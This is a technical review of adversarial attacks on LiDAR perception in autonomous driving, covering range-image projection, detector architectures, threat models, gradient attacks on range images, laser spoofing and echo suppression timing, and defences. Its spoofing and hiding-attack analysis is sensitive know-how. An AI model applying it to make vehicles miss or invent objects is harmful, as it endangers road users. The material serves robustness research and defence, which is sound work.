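# Adversarial attacks on LiDAR perception through range-view projections: threat models, attack families and defences

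## How a LiDAR scan becomes a range image and how networks read it

LiDAR, short for light detection and ranging, measures distance with laser pulses. Self-driving cars and roadside traffic monitors use LiDAR, and neural networks process each scan to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the measurements so that the network detects an object on an empty road or misses a real one. The attacker may shine a laser into the sensor, put a specially shaped object beside the road, or alter the data on the vehicle's computer.

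The effect of any such change depends on how the network receives the scan. A range image is a grid in which each row corresponds to one laser beam, each column to one horizontal angle, and each pixel holds a measured distance. Papers also call this the range view, and older ones the front view. A point cloud holds the same scan as a list of 3D points, usually with the intensity of each return. Most object detectors start from that list and sort the points into cells. Most attacks computed on range images target networks that label every point, while most tests of forged laser signals target detectors that sort points into cells. It is often unclear whether results for one type of network hold for the other, mostly for geometric reasons.

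### Distances along known directions

A LiDAR sensor sends out a short pulse and times the echo. The light covers the path twice, so the distance is r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. A surface 20.64 metres away returns the pulse after about 138 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured surface by 15 centimetres. The direction of each point is set by where the laser was aimed, so a false echo can move a point nearer or farther along its ray but not sideways. *LaserNet* (Meyer, Laddha and colleagues, 2019) describes the Velodyne 64E, a spinning sensor with 64 lasers roughly 0.4 degrees apart in elevation that takes a reading about every 0.2 degrees as it turns. One full turn gives a table of distances, with one entry for each laser at each rotation angle.

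Datasets often supply only the 3D points, and software then has to rebuild the table. For a point (x, y, z) with the sensor at the origin, it first computes the range r, the horizontal angle θ (azimuth) and the vertical angle φ (elevation):

$$r=\sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2},\qquad \theta=\operatorname{atan2}(y,x),\qquad \phi=\arcsin(z/r)$$

For an image of H rows and W columns, covering elevations from φ_down to φ_up, the column u and row v are then

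$$u=\left\lfloor \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)W\right\rfloor,\qquad v=\left\lfloor \frac{\phi_{up}-\phi}{\phi_{up}-\phi_{down}}\,H\right\rfloor$$

with both counts starting from zero and rows running from the top.

On a grid of 64 rows by 1024 columns, consider for example the point (20, 5, −1) metres, which is a little to the left of straight ahead and one metre below the sensor. Its range is √426, or 20.64 metres, its azimuth is 14.04 degrees and its elevation is −2.78 degrees. The column is half of (1 − 14.04/180) times 1024, which rounds down to 472. If the field of view runs from 3 degrees above the horizon to 25 below, a common setting for 64-beam sensors, the row is (3 + 2.78)/28 times 64, which rounds down to 13. Pixel (13, 472) therefore stores 20.64. The row formula in *HARP-NeXt* (2025), a paper on labelling LiDAR points, adds the upper limit of the field of view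 where it should add the size of the lower limit. As written, it would put the same point in row 63, at the bottom of the image.

The formula also assumes evenly spaced beams, which many sensors don't have. *PALIN* (Zhang, Vishnia and colleagues, 2026), which uses a 128-beam Ouster sensor and a 128 by 1024 grid, instead picks the row whose calibrated beam angle is closest to φ. Meyer and colleagues skip the calculation and use the laser's number as the row.

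Going back to 3D uses the inverse relations:

$$x=r\cos\phi\cos\theta,\qquad y=r\cos\phi\sin\theta,\qquad z=r\sin\phi$$

The angles now come from the pixel, so they carry a rounding error. The example point, rebuilt from the centre of pixel (13, 472) and the stored distance, is at (20.01, 4.95, −1.05), about 7 centimetres from its original position. A system that keeps the original coordinates as extra channels avoids this error.

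Collisions, in which several points fall into one pixel, do more damage because the usual rule keeps the nearest point and discards the others. LaserNet follows this rule, as does the simulator that Che, Ren and colleagues (2026) built on range images in *Into the LidarVerse*. If a signpost at 12 metres and a wall at 30 metres share a pixel, the wall's return is lost. A forged point can displace a true one behind it in the same way, provided it enters the point cloud before the software builds the image.

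An ideal sensor would produce no collisions. *ALICE-LRI* (Soutullo, Yermo and colleagues, 2025) explains why real sensors do. Their lasers sit at slightly different positions and angles, and the factory calibration corrects the 3D coordinates for this, so the corrected points no longer line up with a regular grid seen from a single origin. The paper's method estimates the sensor's true geometry from the points themselves, and it loses no points on two complete driving datasets, KITTI and DurLAR. The recurring claim in the detection literature that the range view is lossless holds for native range images, which come from the sensor's own table, but generally fails for images rebuilt from points with the standard formula. The Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recorded drives, distributes native range images.

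### Neighbours, size and occlusion

The alternatives to the range view divide up space. Voxels are small 3D boxes, and pillars are vertical columns that run the full height of the scene. When a network collapses the height dimension, it produces a bird's-eye view, which is a flat map seen from above. *TriLICT* (2026) points out that voxels need a lot of memory at fine resolution, because memory use grows with the cube of the resolution. Pillars need less. Zhang and colleagues use pillars 16 centimetres square over an area of about 102 by 101 metres, or about 404,000 cells, most of them empty, while their range image has 131,072 pixels.

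Neighbouring pixels in a range image represent points that the laser hit in nearly the same direction, whereas neighbours in a voxel grid are close together in the world. One pixel may show a cyclist and the next a building far behind. Che and colleagues note that adjacent pixels can be metres apart in 3D, and that ordinary convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels with fixed weights, can blur the edge between such surfaces.

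An object's size in a range image also depends on its distance. A car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, covers about 29 columns of a 1024-column image at 10 metres and only 6 at 50 metres. In a bird's-eye view the car stays the same size at any distance, but fewer points fall on it as it gets farther away. Meyer and colleagues put the number of points at anywhere from several thousand on a near object to one on a far object. A range-view network must therefore learn to recognise the same car at many scales, while the difficulty for a bird's-eye-view network is recognising it from fewer and fewer points.

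The range image also records the space each laser beam passed through. A pixel value of 20.64 metres implies that the space up to that distance is free and that nothing is known about the space beyond it. Meyer and colleagues observe that this occlusion information is lost once the points are spread over a map. A pillar detector can then accept a cluster of points behind a solid wall, although no beam could have reached it. Several defences use this occlusion information. Some check how one object hides another (inter-occlusion) and how an object's near side hides its own interior (intra-occlusion). Others are based on the argument that a range-view network should resist forged points better.

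### From grid to boxes

A 3D object detector predicts a labelled box for each object, with a position, size, heading and confidence score. Range-view detectors usually predict a box at every pixel, then merge these predictions.

LaserNet feeds five channels to its network: range, height, azimuth, intensity, and a flag for whether the pixel contains a return. For each point, the network outputs class probabilities and several candidate boxes, each with an uncertainty and a weight. It needs several candidates because the data are often consistent with more than one box. For example, the front of a lorry is easy to recognise as a vehicle but gives little indication of the lorry's length. The system groups the predicted box centres in bins half a metre wide, combines the predictions in each group so that the more certain ones count for more, and then removes duplicates.

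Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) designed *RangeDet* to address two problems they thought earlier range-view detectors had neglected. The first is that objects change scale with distance, so they assign objects to different layers of the network by distance, with breaks at 15 and 30 metres. The second is that the network computes on pixels but must produce outputs in metres. For this they designed the Meta-Kernel, a convolution whose weights depend on the 3D offsets between a pixel and its neighbours, so that a neighbouring pixel on a distant wall is weighted differently from one on the same car. *RangeDet* then averages overlapping boxes, weighted by score, which benefits from the very large number of proposals a range image yields.

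In *What Matters in Range View 3D Object Detection*, Wilson, Pontes and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the main components, tested them on two datasets and found that some were unnecessary. They confirmed that the Meta-Kernel helps, but separate layers for separate distances brought little or no gain in accuracy. Thinning the proposals by distance worked at least as well. Their system keeps one in eight proposals within 30 metres, one in two from 30 to 50 metres, and all of them beyond that. They also train the confidence score on how close a proposed box centre is to the true one, with a target of exp(−d²/0.75²) for a centre d metres off. A box half a metre off gets a target of 0.64, and one a metre off gets 0.17.

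Pillar detectors such as PointPillars predict objects from a bird's-eye map. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, a small network turns the points in each pillar into a list of numbers, called features. The system writes these features into the matching cell of the map, and a 2D convolutional network processes the map at three resolutions. The last stage starts from preset boxes, called anchors, and predicts a class score for each, along with corrections to its position, size and heading. Voxel detectors such as VoxelNet and SECOND instead compute features for small boxes of space and process them in 3D before predicting objects. CenterPoint looks for object centres on the map instead of using anchors.

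In a range-view detector, each forged pixel can propose its own bounding box and also alters the features of the pixels around it. A pillar detector combines the points in each cell, and twenty forged points in a few empty cells can change the local feature map considerably.

### How accurate range-view detectors are now

Scoring a detector starts with intersection over union (IoU), the volume shared by a predicted box and a true box divided by the total volume they cover. For two identical boxes 4 metres long, a shift of 0.5 metres along their length gives an IoU of 3.5/4.5, or 0.78, and a shift of one metre gives 0.6. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026) lists Waymo's required IoU as 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, so a vehicle box shifted by one metre in this example counts as a miss.

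Average precision (AP) combines many such decisions. The evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and gradually lowers the cut-off, computing precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) and recall (the share of true objects found) at each step. AP is the mean precision across recall levels, and KITTI's AP40 uses 40 levels. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over object classes. Waymo's Level 1 score counts only objects with more than about five LiDAR points, while Level 2 includes objects with as few as one. Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU, and averages AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Comparing an AP of 34 on Argoverse 2 with an AP of 75 on Waymo therefore does not show which detector is better.

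The comparisons by Fan and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues give these Level 1 results on Waymo's validation drives:

| Detector | Input | Vehicle AP | Pedestrian AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaserNet | range image | 52.1 | 63.4 |
| RangeDet | range image | 72.9 | 75.9 |
| 2024 range-view model | range image | 75.2 | 81.0 |
| PointPillars, three implementations | pillars | 56.6 to 71.6 | 59.3 to 70.6 |
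| Voxel R-CNN | voxels | 75.6 | not given |
| SWFormer | voxels | 77.8 | 80.9 |

The range view has gone from far behind to roughly level. PointPillars alone varies by 15 points on vehicles depending on who implemented it, so a gap of two or three points between families is weak evidence about the representation itself. Distance matters as well. Beyond 50 metres RangeDet reached 65.7 on pedestrians, against 56.8 for the best bird's-eye-view competitor with a reported score, but on vehicles it trailed Voxel R-CNN by 48.9 to 53.2. On Argoverse 2, with its 26 classes, the 2024 model scored 34.4 mAP and the voxel detector VoxelNeXt 30.7. (The accompanying text gives the lead as 0.9 points, which doesn't match the table's figures.)

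That 2024 model still seems to be the reference point for range-view detection from LiDAR alone. *LiDAR-Camera Range-View fusion for 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a camera. *Polar Hierarchical Mamba* (Zhang, Chou and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) presents a detector that is related to range-view detectors but isn't one. It processes each scan in slices as the sensor turns, using polar coordinates, and matches full-scan detectors on Waymo at twice the throughput. *AevaScenes* (2026), a benchmark for long-range detection, takes all its learned baselines from the voxel and bird's-eye-view families. Range-view detectors were competitive in the last good comparison, but there is no current head-to-head result, and few people appear to be building them.

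### Labelling points instead of drawing boxes

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or vegetation to every point. The range image suits this task much better. The network labels each pixel, and the software copies the labels back to the points. *RangeSAM* (Kühn, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to a large pretrained image model. Copying alone would give all points that share a pixel the same label, which is wrong when the pixel covers both a pole and the wall behind it. RangeNet++, one of the standard networks, therefore adds a clean-up step after projecting the labels back to 3D.

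Segmentation and detection networks produce different outputs, so an attack result on one can't be converted into a result on the other without running the second experiment. An attack on segmentation may succeed by changing the labels of scattered car pixels to "road", and the researcher can count each changed pixel. To hide the same car from a detector, the attacker has to suppress or displace every box proposed for it, because the merging step still outputs a box if one high-scoring proposal remains. An attack that changes a third of the labels on a car might not remove its box.

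### Adversarial examples and how to score them

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a network get it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), limits the change. Under the maximum norm, the most common measure of size, no pixel may change by more than ε. The Euclidean norm instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest do not change. The units of ε matter as much as the norm. Many networks rescale distances to the interval from −1 to 1, and if that interval represents 0 to 80 metres, an ε of 0.01 allows a shift of 40 centimetres.

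Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find such an input. Let x be the original scan, y the correct output, and L the loss, a number that measures the network's error. Under the maximum norm, each step computes

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x}L(x_t,y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the error. The step size α sets how far to move, and the projection Π returns any pixel that exceeds the budget ε to the nearest allowed value. Suppose the pixel from the earlier example holds 20.64 metres, ε is 10 centimetres, α is 4 centimetres, and the gradient stays positive. The first two steps raise the value to 20.68 and 20.72 metres. The third would raise it to 20.76, but the projection limits it to 20.74. To hide an object, an attacker replaces L with a loss that rises as the detector's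 confidence in that object falls.

PGD needs the network's gradients, which are easy to use with a range image because a point's distance can change smoothly while its pixel stays the same. Moving a point in 3D is harder because the network's input changes abruptly when the point crosses from one voxel into the next, and the gradient doesn't capture that change. On its own, PGD also doesn't limit the changes to those a laser could produce. It can change 60,000 pixels by different amounts, which would be much harder to do on a road than in a file.

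Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the intended false or missing detection. The rate depends on what counts as success. For a hiding attack, success might mean that no box overlaps the car with an IoU of at least 0.7, so pushing the predicted box a metre forward would count, or it might mean that no box appears near the car at all. The rate also depends on the confidence cut-off and on whether researchers exclude objects that the detector had already missed before the attack, as they should. Average precision is a poor substitute for ASR. If an attacker hides one car in every scan, out of twenty that the detector would otherwise find, the ASR is 100 per cent, but recall falls by only five points.

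## What attackers are assumed to know, change and want

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can access, what they know, what they want and how much they may change. Studies of LiDAR attacks differ on all four, so two papers that each report an 80 per cent success rate may have measured different things.

### Ways into the measurements

*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR perception, separates digital attacks from physical ones. A digital attacker alters the points before they reach the perception network, without touching the scene. On a real vehicle, this requires access to the onboard computer or its link to the sensor. The attacker can also replace whole scans. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) gives the example of a car following another at 110 km/h.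 The attacker records the following car's scans and replays them once the leading car slows, so the following car's software detects no reason to brake.

A physical attacker can send signals to the sensor. In laser spoofing, a device detects the sensor's pulses and sends back its own, timed to look like echoes. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) places this device at the roadside or in a vehicle driving nearby. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) adds a mechanic who attaches the device during a short time alone with the car. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) uses electromagnetic interference instead of light.

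The attacker's remaining option is to put something in the scene, such as a specially shaped object, a mirror or a material that absorbs the laser. In *DisorientLiDAR* (2025), the attacker covers chosen spots along a road with absorbing fabric or coating, but targets the car's estimate of its own position, not its object detector. Objects have an advantage over lasers when the target vehicle has several sensors. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) assumes that a relay attacker can spoof only one LiDAR, while a single object may deceive more than one.

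Many experiments are partly digital and partly physical. Cao and colleagues, for example, measured indoors what their laser could do, then added points to recorded road scans within the limits they had measured.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and gradients, a black-box attacker has neither, and a grey-box attacker has something in between, such as the general type of network. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues extend this scale to the sensor in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*. Full knowledge then includes scan timing, calibration and all pre-processing, while partial knowledge covers what anyone could look up or observe, such as the LiDAR's make and scan pattern. The extension is useful because attackers often know much more about either the network or the sensor than about the other. For example, the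 PhantomLiDAR attacker has no access to the perception network but knows the sensor model and may practise on a similar unit.

"Black-box" also has two easily confused meanings. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing LiDAR networks, includes a black-box attack that may query the detector up to 1,000 times per target and improve its false points after each response. An attacker at the roadside could not get 1,000 confidence scores for one scan. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) assumes a black-box attacker who has no access to the perception system and prepares point patterns in advance. Because this attacker has much less access, a successful attack is correspondingly more significant.

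Some attacks also require knowledge of the scene. The attack in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) requires no knowledge of the network, but the attacker must know roughly where the target object is, because the false points must lie in the same wedge of space as the target, as seen from the vehicle. PGD requires the complete scan that it will alter.

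### Whether the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. Stopping older attacks alone is weak evidence that a defence is effective, because those attacks were optimised to fool a detector without it. Attackers can learn how a defence works by reading the paper that describes it or buying a car that runs it.

Sun and colleagues handle this sensibly by changing the assumptions with the question. Their attacker knows nothing about the network when they test the attack, but has white-box access when they test their defences. One of those defences rejects a detected vehicle if too much of its box is space that laser beams have passed through. The attacker can't do much about the empty space, but could try to make the detector draw a smaller box. The adaptive attack therefore solves

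$$\min_{\theta,\tau}\; L_{adv}(\theta,\tau)+\lambda\,V_B(\theta,\tau)$$

where θ and τ rotate and shift a pattern of false points, L_adv falls as the detector becomes more confident in the fake vehicle, V_B is the volume of the predicted box, and λ sets how much the volume counts.

Sun and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to its search method, which moves the whole pattern together and so barely changes the size of the box. An attacker who could place each point separately might do better, and Sun and colleagues accept that later work may break their defences. Passing an adaptive test is evidence only that a defence resists the attack the researchers devised. For a network that cleans range images before segmentation, the corresponding test would compute gradients through the cleaning step and the segmentation network together.

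### What the attacker wants

Early studies of laser attacks tried to make the car detect a false vehicle just ahead, at about 5 metres for Cao and colleagues and 5 to 8 metres for Sun and colleagues. A false vehicle that close may make the planning software brake hard, and a car waiting at a traffic light may never set off. Hiding a real object is more dangerous, since the car may drive into it.

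Guesmi and Shafique list two further outcomes. A detector may report the object in the wrong place, which amounts to both a missing object and a false one, or it may report the right box with the wrong label. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated spoofing, scores hiding attacks by the 0.7 IoU threshold, so a displaced box can count as a hidden vehicle.

Attacks on segmentation usually have the looser goal of making as many labels wrong as possible. The LiDAR-SHIELD attacks on detectors similarly raise the overall error. Gkillas and colleagues report the fall in mAP, which doesn't distinguish between missing, displaced and false boxes.

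### How much the attacker may change

The attacker's budget depends on the type of access. For edited point clouds, LiDAR-SHIELD limits how far each point may move (5, 7 or 10 centimetres), what share of the points the attacker may delete (0.5 to 1.5 per cent) or how many points they may add (300). For edited range images, it limits the change in pixel values. Spoofing studies limit the number of false points and the horizontal angle they cover. Capraru and colleagues instead define the attack budget as the smallest number of false points that achieves the goal, which they find by experiment rather than set beforehand.

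*Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) defines the pixel budget ε as the largest change to any single pixel. LiDAR-SHIELD, by largely the same researchers, defines it for one of its attacks as the Euclidean norm of the change over the whole image. Both papers use ε values of 3, 6 and 9, without a unit, on the same network and dataset, and report the same scores. Spread evenly over a 64 by 1024 image, a Euclidean norm of 3 allows a change of about 0.012 per pixel, which is 1/256 of the change allowed by the first definition. If the matching scores come from one experiment, as seems likely, one of the two descriptions is wrong.

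Some attacks have no distance budget. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) describes generating whole range images that fool a segmentation network. These images must look like real scans, but they don't have to stay close to a particular one.

In hiding attacks, the choice of budget involves a trade-off. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) contrasts attacks that shift or add a few points with attacks that blank out a whole wedge of the view. Blanking a wedge works better, but the laser has to cover a large area and may overheat.

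### What is physically possible, ray by ray

Each pixel of a native range image corresponds to one laser firing in one direction, so the range image is convenient for analysing what a physical attacker can do.

A false echo writes a new distance into a pixel. Suppose a spoofer stands D metres from the sensor and answers each pulse after a delay τ. The pulse takes D/c to arrive and the answer takes D/c to return, so the sensor computes a distance of

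$$r'=D+\frac{c\tau}{2}$$

A spoofer 10 metres away that receives the sensor's pulse and waits 20 nanoseconds before replying creates a point at 13 metres. It can't create a point at 6 metres by replying to that pulse, because an echo from 6 metres arrives 40 nanoseconds after firing and the spoofer's reply can't arrive before 67. To create nearer points, the attacker must send the false pulse early, which is possible if the sensor fires on a predictable schedule. Cao and colleagues timed their pulses to match later firings for this reason. Timing also determines which pixel changes, because the sensor assigns each echo to the laser it has just fired.

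ATLAS sorts true and false points into a grid of 2,651 horizontal angles by 64 beams, then applies simple rules to decide which points on each ray to keep. It removes a false point that lies behind all the true returns. When a false point lies in front of them, ATLAS keeps it and removes the true returns, except for a 1 per cent chance that the nearest one survives as a second echo. Under these rules, a false echo can shorten the nearest distance on a ray but never lengthen it. A sensor that reports the strongest echo instead of the nearest would need a different rule.

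A suppressed echo leaves its pixel empty. The attacker in *You Can't See Me* (2022) suppresses echoes by injecting pulses that seem to come from closer than the sensor's minimum operating distance, so that the true echo never enters the scan. If a car is hidden this way, the image shows a hole instead of open road, because the laser beam stopped at the car and the sensor has no measurement of the road behind it. Filling the hole convincingly would take a false echo at the right distance in every pixel, whereas someone editing the file can paste in some road.

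An object changes only the measurements from rays that hit it. An ordinary surface shortens the measured distance, an absorbing one gives no return, and a mirror can send the beam elsewhere and produce a wrong distance. A board half a metre wide covers about 8 columns of a 1024-column range image at 10 metres and 2 columns at 40 metres. The attack also has to keep working as the car approaches and the object's position and size in the image change.

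In symbols, let R be the true range image, R′ the altered one, and S the set of pixels that the attacker's signal or object can reach. The usual digital and physical constraints are then

$$\text{digital: } |R'_{ij}-R_{ij}|\le\varepsilon \text{ for all } (i,j)\qquad\qquad \text{physical: } R'_{ij}=R_{ij} \text{ for } (i,j)\notin S$$

Within S, a physical attacker may erase a distance or change it by many metres, subject to the rules above, whereas a digital attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly.

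Attacks on 3D points can break the geometry in another way. LiDAR-SHIELD lets each point move up to 10 centimetres in any direction. At a distance of 20 metres, moving a point 10 centimetres sideways shifts its angle by 0.29 degrees, which is most of the width of a column in a 1024-column image. The point may end up in its neighbour's pixel, or in a direction that no laser measured.

### Two attacks compared

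Two attackers might alter the same 64 by 1024 range image, which has a return in every pixel. One shifts every return by 10 centimetres. The other replaces 60 returns at 30 metres with false ones at 6 metres, all within a 10-degree sector.

| | 10 cm on every return | 60 false returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 65,536 | 60 |
| Largest change | 0.1 m | 24 m |
| Euclidean norm of the change | 25.6 m | 186 m |
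| Horizontal angle | 360 degrees | 10 degrees |

The first attack is smaller under both norms that adversarial research normally uses, but only someone who controls the data could carry it out. A roadside laser sits in one direction from the car, and Cao and colleagues' device covered 8 degrees. A shift of 10 centimetres changes the timing by 0.67 nanoseconds, so a false pulse would largely overlap the true echo it was meant to replace. Sun and colleagues could place false points only to within about 10 centimetres, an error as large as the intended shift. PGD also calculates the shifts from the finished scan, whereas a physical attacker would have to send the pulses while the sensor was still recording it. Electromagnetic interference might reach the electronics whichever way the sensor's laser points, but giving each of 65,536 pixels its own chosen offset is much harder than disturbing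 them.

The attack is still worth studying. When Gkillas and colleagues optimised shifts of 10 centimetres for LiDAR-SHIELD, the PointPillars detector kept only about 11 per cent of its original mAP on KITTI. Random noise of the same size would not count as an attack. The result is relevant to compromised software and shows how sensitive the network is, but it is weaker evidence about lasers. Gkillas and colleagues describe white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk, but that bound covers only attacks within the same perturbation budget. Moving sixty returns by 24 metres each far exceeds a 10-centimetre limit, so a detector that withstood every perturbation within that limit might still report a fake car.

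The 60 false returns are within the limits measured on hardware. Cao and colleagues could reliably produce 60 points, and Sun and colleagues later produced up to 200 within 10 degrees. A 10-degree sector of this image has about 1,800 pixels, so the 60 false returns fill about 3 per cent of it. Sun and colleagues reported that a real vehicle at close range produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees.

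Besides staying within the limits on number and angle, the attacker must keep the laser aimed at a moving sensor and synchronized with it. Both teams took their limits from a 16-beam LiDAR, while the KITTI scans that Sun and colleagues attacked come from a 64-beam one. An experiment that checked only the number of points could place some between laser rays or behind a wall, where the sensor couldn't detect them. Sun and colleagues avoided this by moving each false point onto the nearest laser ray and merging the points with the scan so that nearer points hid those behind them. They also argue that norm limits are the wrong constraint for spoofing, because those limits are meant to keep changes to a photograph invisible to people, and people don't look at point clouds.

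The table below lists the usual combinations. Any of them becomes an adaptive attack if the attacker also designs it to defeat a known defence.

| Threat model | Usual knowledge | Possible change to a range image | Budget | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range-image editing | Full, or many queries | Any pixel, all at once | Value per pixel, or norm over the image | Wrong labels |
| Point-cloud editing | Full, or many queries | Points moved (even off their rays), deleted or added | Centimetres per point, share deleted, number added | Lower accuracy, missing or false objects |
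| Scan replacement | None of the network, for replay | The entire image | None, or realism | Outdated or misread scene |
| Signal injection | Sensor timing; sometimes the network | New distances on existing rays in a sector | Number of points, angular width | False object |
| Signal removal | Sensor timing, direction of the target | Empty pixels in a sector | Angular width | Missing object |
| Placed object | From none to full | Nearer, empty or wrong distances on the rays it intercepts | Size, shape, material, position | Missing, false or displaced object |

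## Experiments that alter range images directly

An attacker who controls the vehicle's computer can edit the range image's pixels after the software builds it. Researchers have so far tested such edits on segmentation networks, and they report the damage as a fall in mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the average IoU over all classes. For labelled pixels, the IoU of the class "car" is the number correctly labelled car divided by the number that are car, are labelled car, or both.

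In 2022 Zhou, Lei and colleagues, in *Towards Improving the Anti-attack Capability of the RangeNet++*, moved each pixel's value towards the average of its eight neighbours. This attack blurs the edges between objects and needs no gradients. It lowered RangeNet++'s score from 40.7 to 27.0 mIoU on SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label on every point. Most of the later attacks use gradients.

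### Following the gradient

Gkillas and colleagues devised their 2025 attack partly to test a network that cleans range images. The attack targets LENet, which Jiao, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe as a compact range-view segmentation network with about 4.7 million parameters that labels 26 scans a second.

Let Y be the clean range image, Z the true labels and Δ the change to each pixel. The attack looks for the Δ that solves

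$$\min_{\Delta}\; J=-L_{seg}(Y+\Delta,\,Z)+\lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2\qquad\text{subject to } |\Delta_{ij}|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel}$$

L_seg is the segmentation loss, so minimising its negative makes the labels as wrong as possible. The second term adds up the squared changes over the image and, weighted by λ, discourages large edits. Starting from the clean image, each step computes

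$$Y^{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\left(Y^{t}-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla J(Y^t)}{\lVert\nabla J(Y^t)\rVert_F^2}\right)$$

where Clip is PGD's usual projection.

Sign-based PGD changes every pixel by the same amount, whereas this version changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so the largest changes fall where the network is most sensitive. The square in the denominator makes the steps longer as the gradient gets weaker. It is probably a mistake in the formula, since the usual practice is to divide by the plain norm, which gives every step the length α.

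Gkillas and colleagues ran the attack on SemanticKITTI and on SemanticPOSS, a set of campus scans stored as images of 40 by 1800 pixels. On SemanticPOSS, LENet's mIoU fell from 0.527 to 0.398, 0.365 and 0.344 at ε values of 3, 6 and 9. On SemanticKITTI, it fell from 0.647 to 0.501, 0.469 and 0.417 at the same settings.

The average hides large differences between classes. At ε = 6 on SemanticPOSS, IoU fell from 0.787 to 0.417 for cars, but only from 0.765 to 0.671 for people and from 0.812 to 0.748 for the ground. It fell from 0.422 to 0.016 for bins and from 0.282 to 0.031 for the class that covers cones and stones. Those two of the thirteen classes account for 31 per cent of the total fall, although errors on cars would matter far more to a planner.

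### Moving points in 3D or changing pixels in place

The 2025 paper also compares this attack with one that moves points in 3D before projection. The range-image attack lowered LENet's score on SemanticPOSS nearly twice as much as the 3D attack did, to 0.365 rather than 0.444. Gkillas and colleagues attribute the gap to the projection, which they say distorts and weakens changes made in 3D.

The score of 0.365 is for ε = 6. Gkillas and colleagues don't name the 3D attack's method or give its budget, so we can't tell whether the two attackers could change the scan by comparable amounts. The range-image attack did more harm than the 3D attack even at ε = 3, but we can't interpret that difference without knowing how far the 3D points moved.

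Projecting points onto a range image can remove most of the effect of a small sideways shift. On a 1024-column grid, each column spans 0.35 degrees, or about 12 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. If an attack moves a point at that distance 10 centimetres sideways and the point stays in its column, its measured range changes from 20 metres to 20.00025, a quarter of a millimetre. A 10-centimetre shift along the ray would change the pixel's range value by the full 10 centimetres. For a shift in a random direction, on average only half the distance lies along the ray.

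Whether the point stays in its column depends on where in the column it started and how far away it is. A sideways shift of 10 centimetres leaves no points in their original column at 10 metres, just under a fifth at 20 metres, and two thirds at 50 metres, where a column is 31 centimetres wide. The columns of the SemanticPOSS images are narrower, about 7 centimetres at 20 metres, so every such shift at that distance would have moved the point into another column in the experiment that produced the 0.444.

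When a point crosses into another pixel, the damage depends on where it lands. In the middle of a car door, it lands on a neighbour with almost the same range. One of the two points disappears, and the pixel that the shifted point left may be empty. At the edge of a car 20 metres away, the point may land in a pixel that showed a wall at 30 metres. The nearest-point rule then keeps the car's range, so a shift of 10 centimetres changes the pixel's value by 10 metres. Rounding to a pixel has no useful gradient, so the attack produces this effect only by accident. *Rethinking Range View Representation for LiDAR Segmentation* (2023) lists related problems that range-view networks have without any attacker: limited horizontal resolution, holes in the image, and shapes that deform when the points become pixels.

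As Zhou and colleagues describe it, RangeNet++ stores five values in each pixel: the range, the x, y and z coordinates, and the strength of the return. Later networks in this family commonly do the same. A sideways shift that barely changes the range still changes x or y by up to 10 centimetres, and the network receives that change. The claim that projection removes sideways changes is therefore fully true only for a network that reads range alone.

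With equal limits, the best possible 3D attack must do at least as much damage as the best range-image attack, as long as neither writes into empty pixels. Changing a pixel's range by up to 10 centimetres is equivalent to moving its point up to 10 centimetres along the ray. An attacker who may move points up to 10 centimetres in any direction can make all of those moves and others. If a 3D attack does worse, its search missed a stronger attack, perhaps because it computed gradients without accounting for the projection.

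The comparison suggests that anyone testing a range-view network should compute the attack on the input the network reads. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) raises the corresponding problem of points that move into a different voxel. The comparison doesn't show that an attacker who can move real points is less dangerous than one who can edit pixels. A fair test would limit both attacks to the same displacement in centimetres and compute both through the projection.

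### What the budgets mean in metres

The 2025 paper gives no unit for ε. If the unit were metres per pixel, even the smallest budget used on SemanticKITTI and SemanticPOSS would let every point in the scan move by 3 metres, which is hard to reconcile with Gkillas and colleagues' aim of an imperceptible change.

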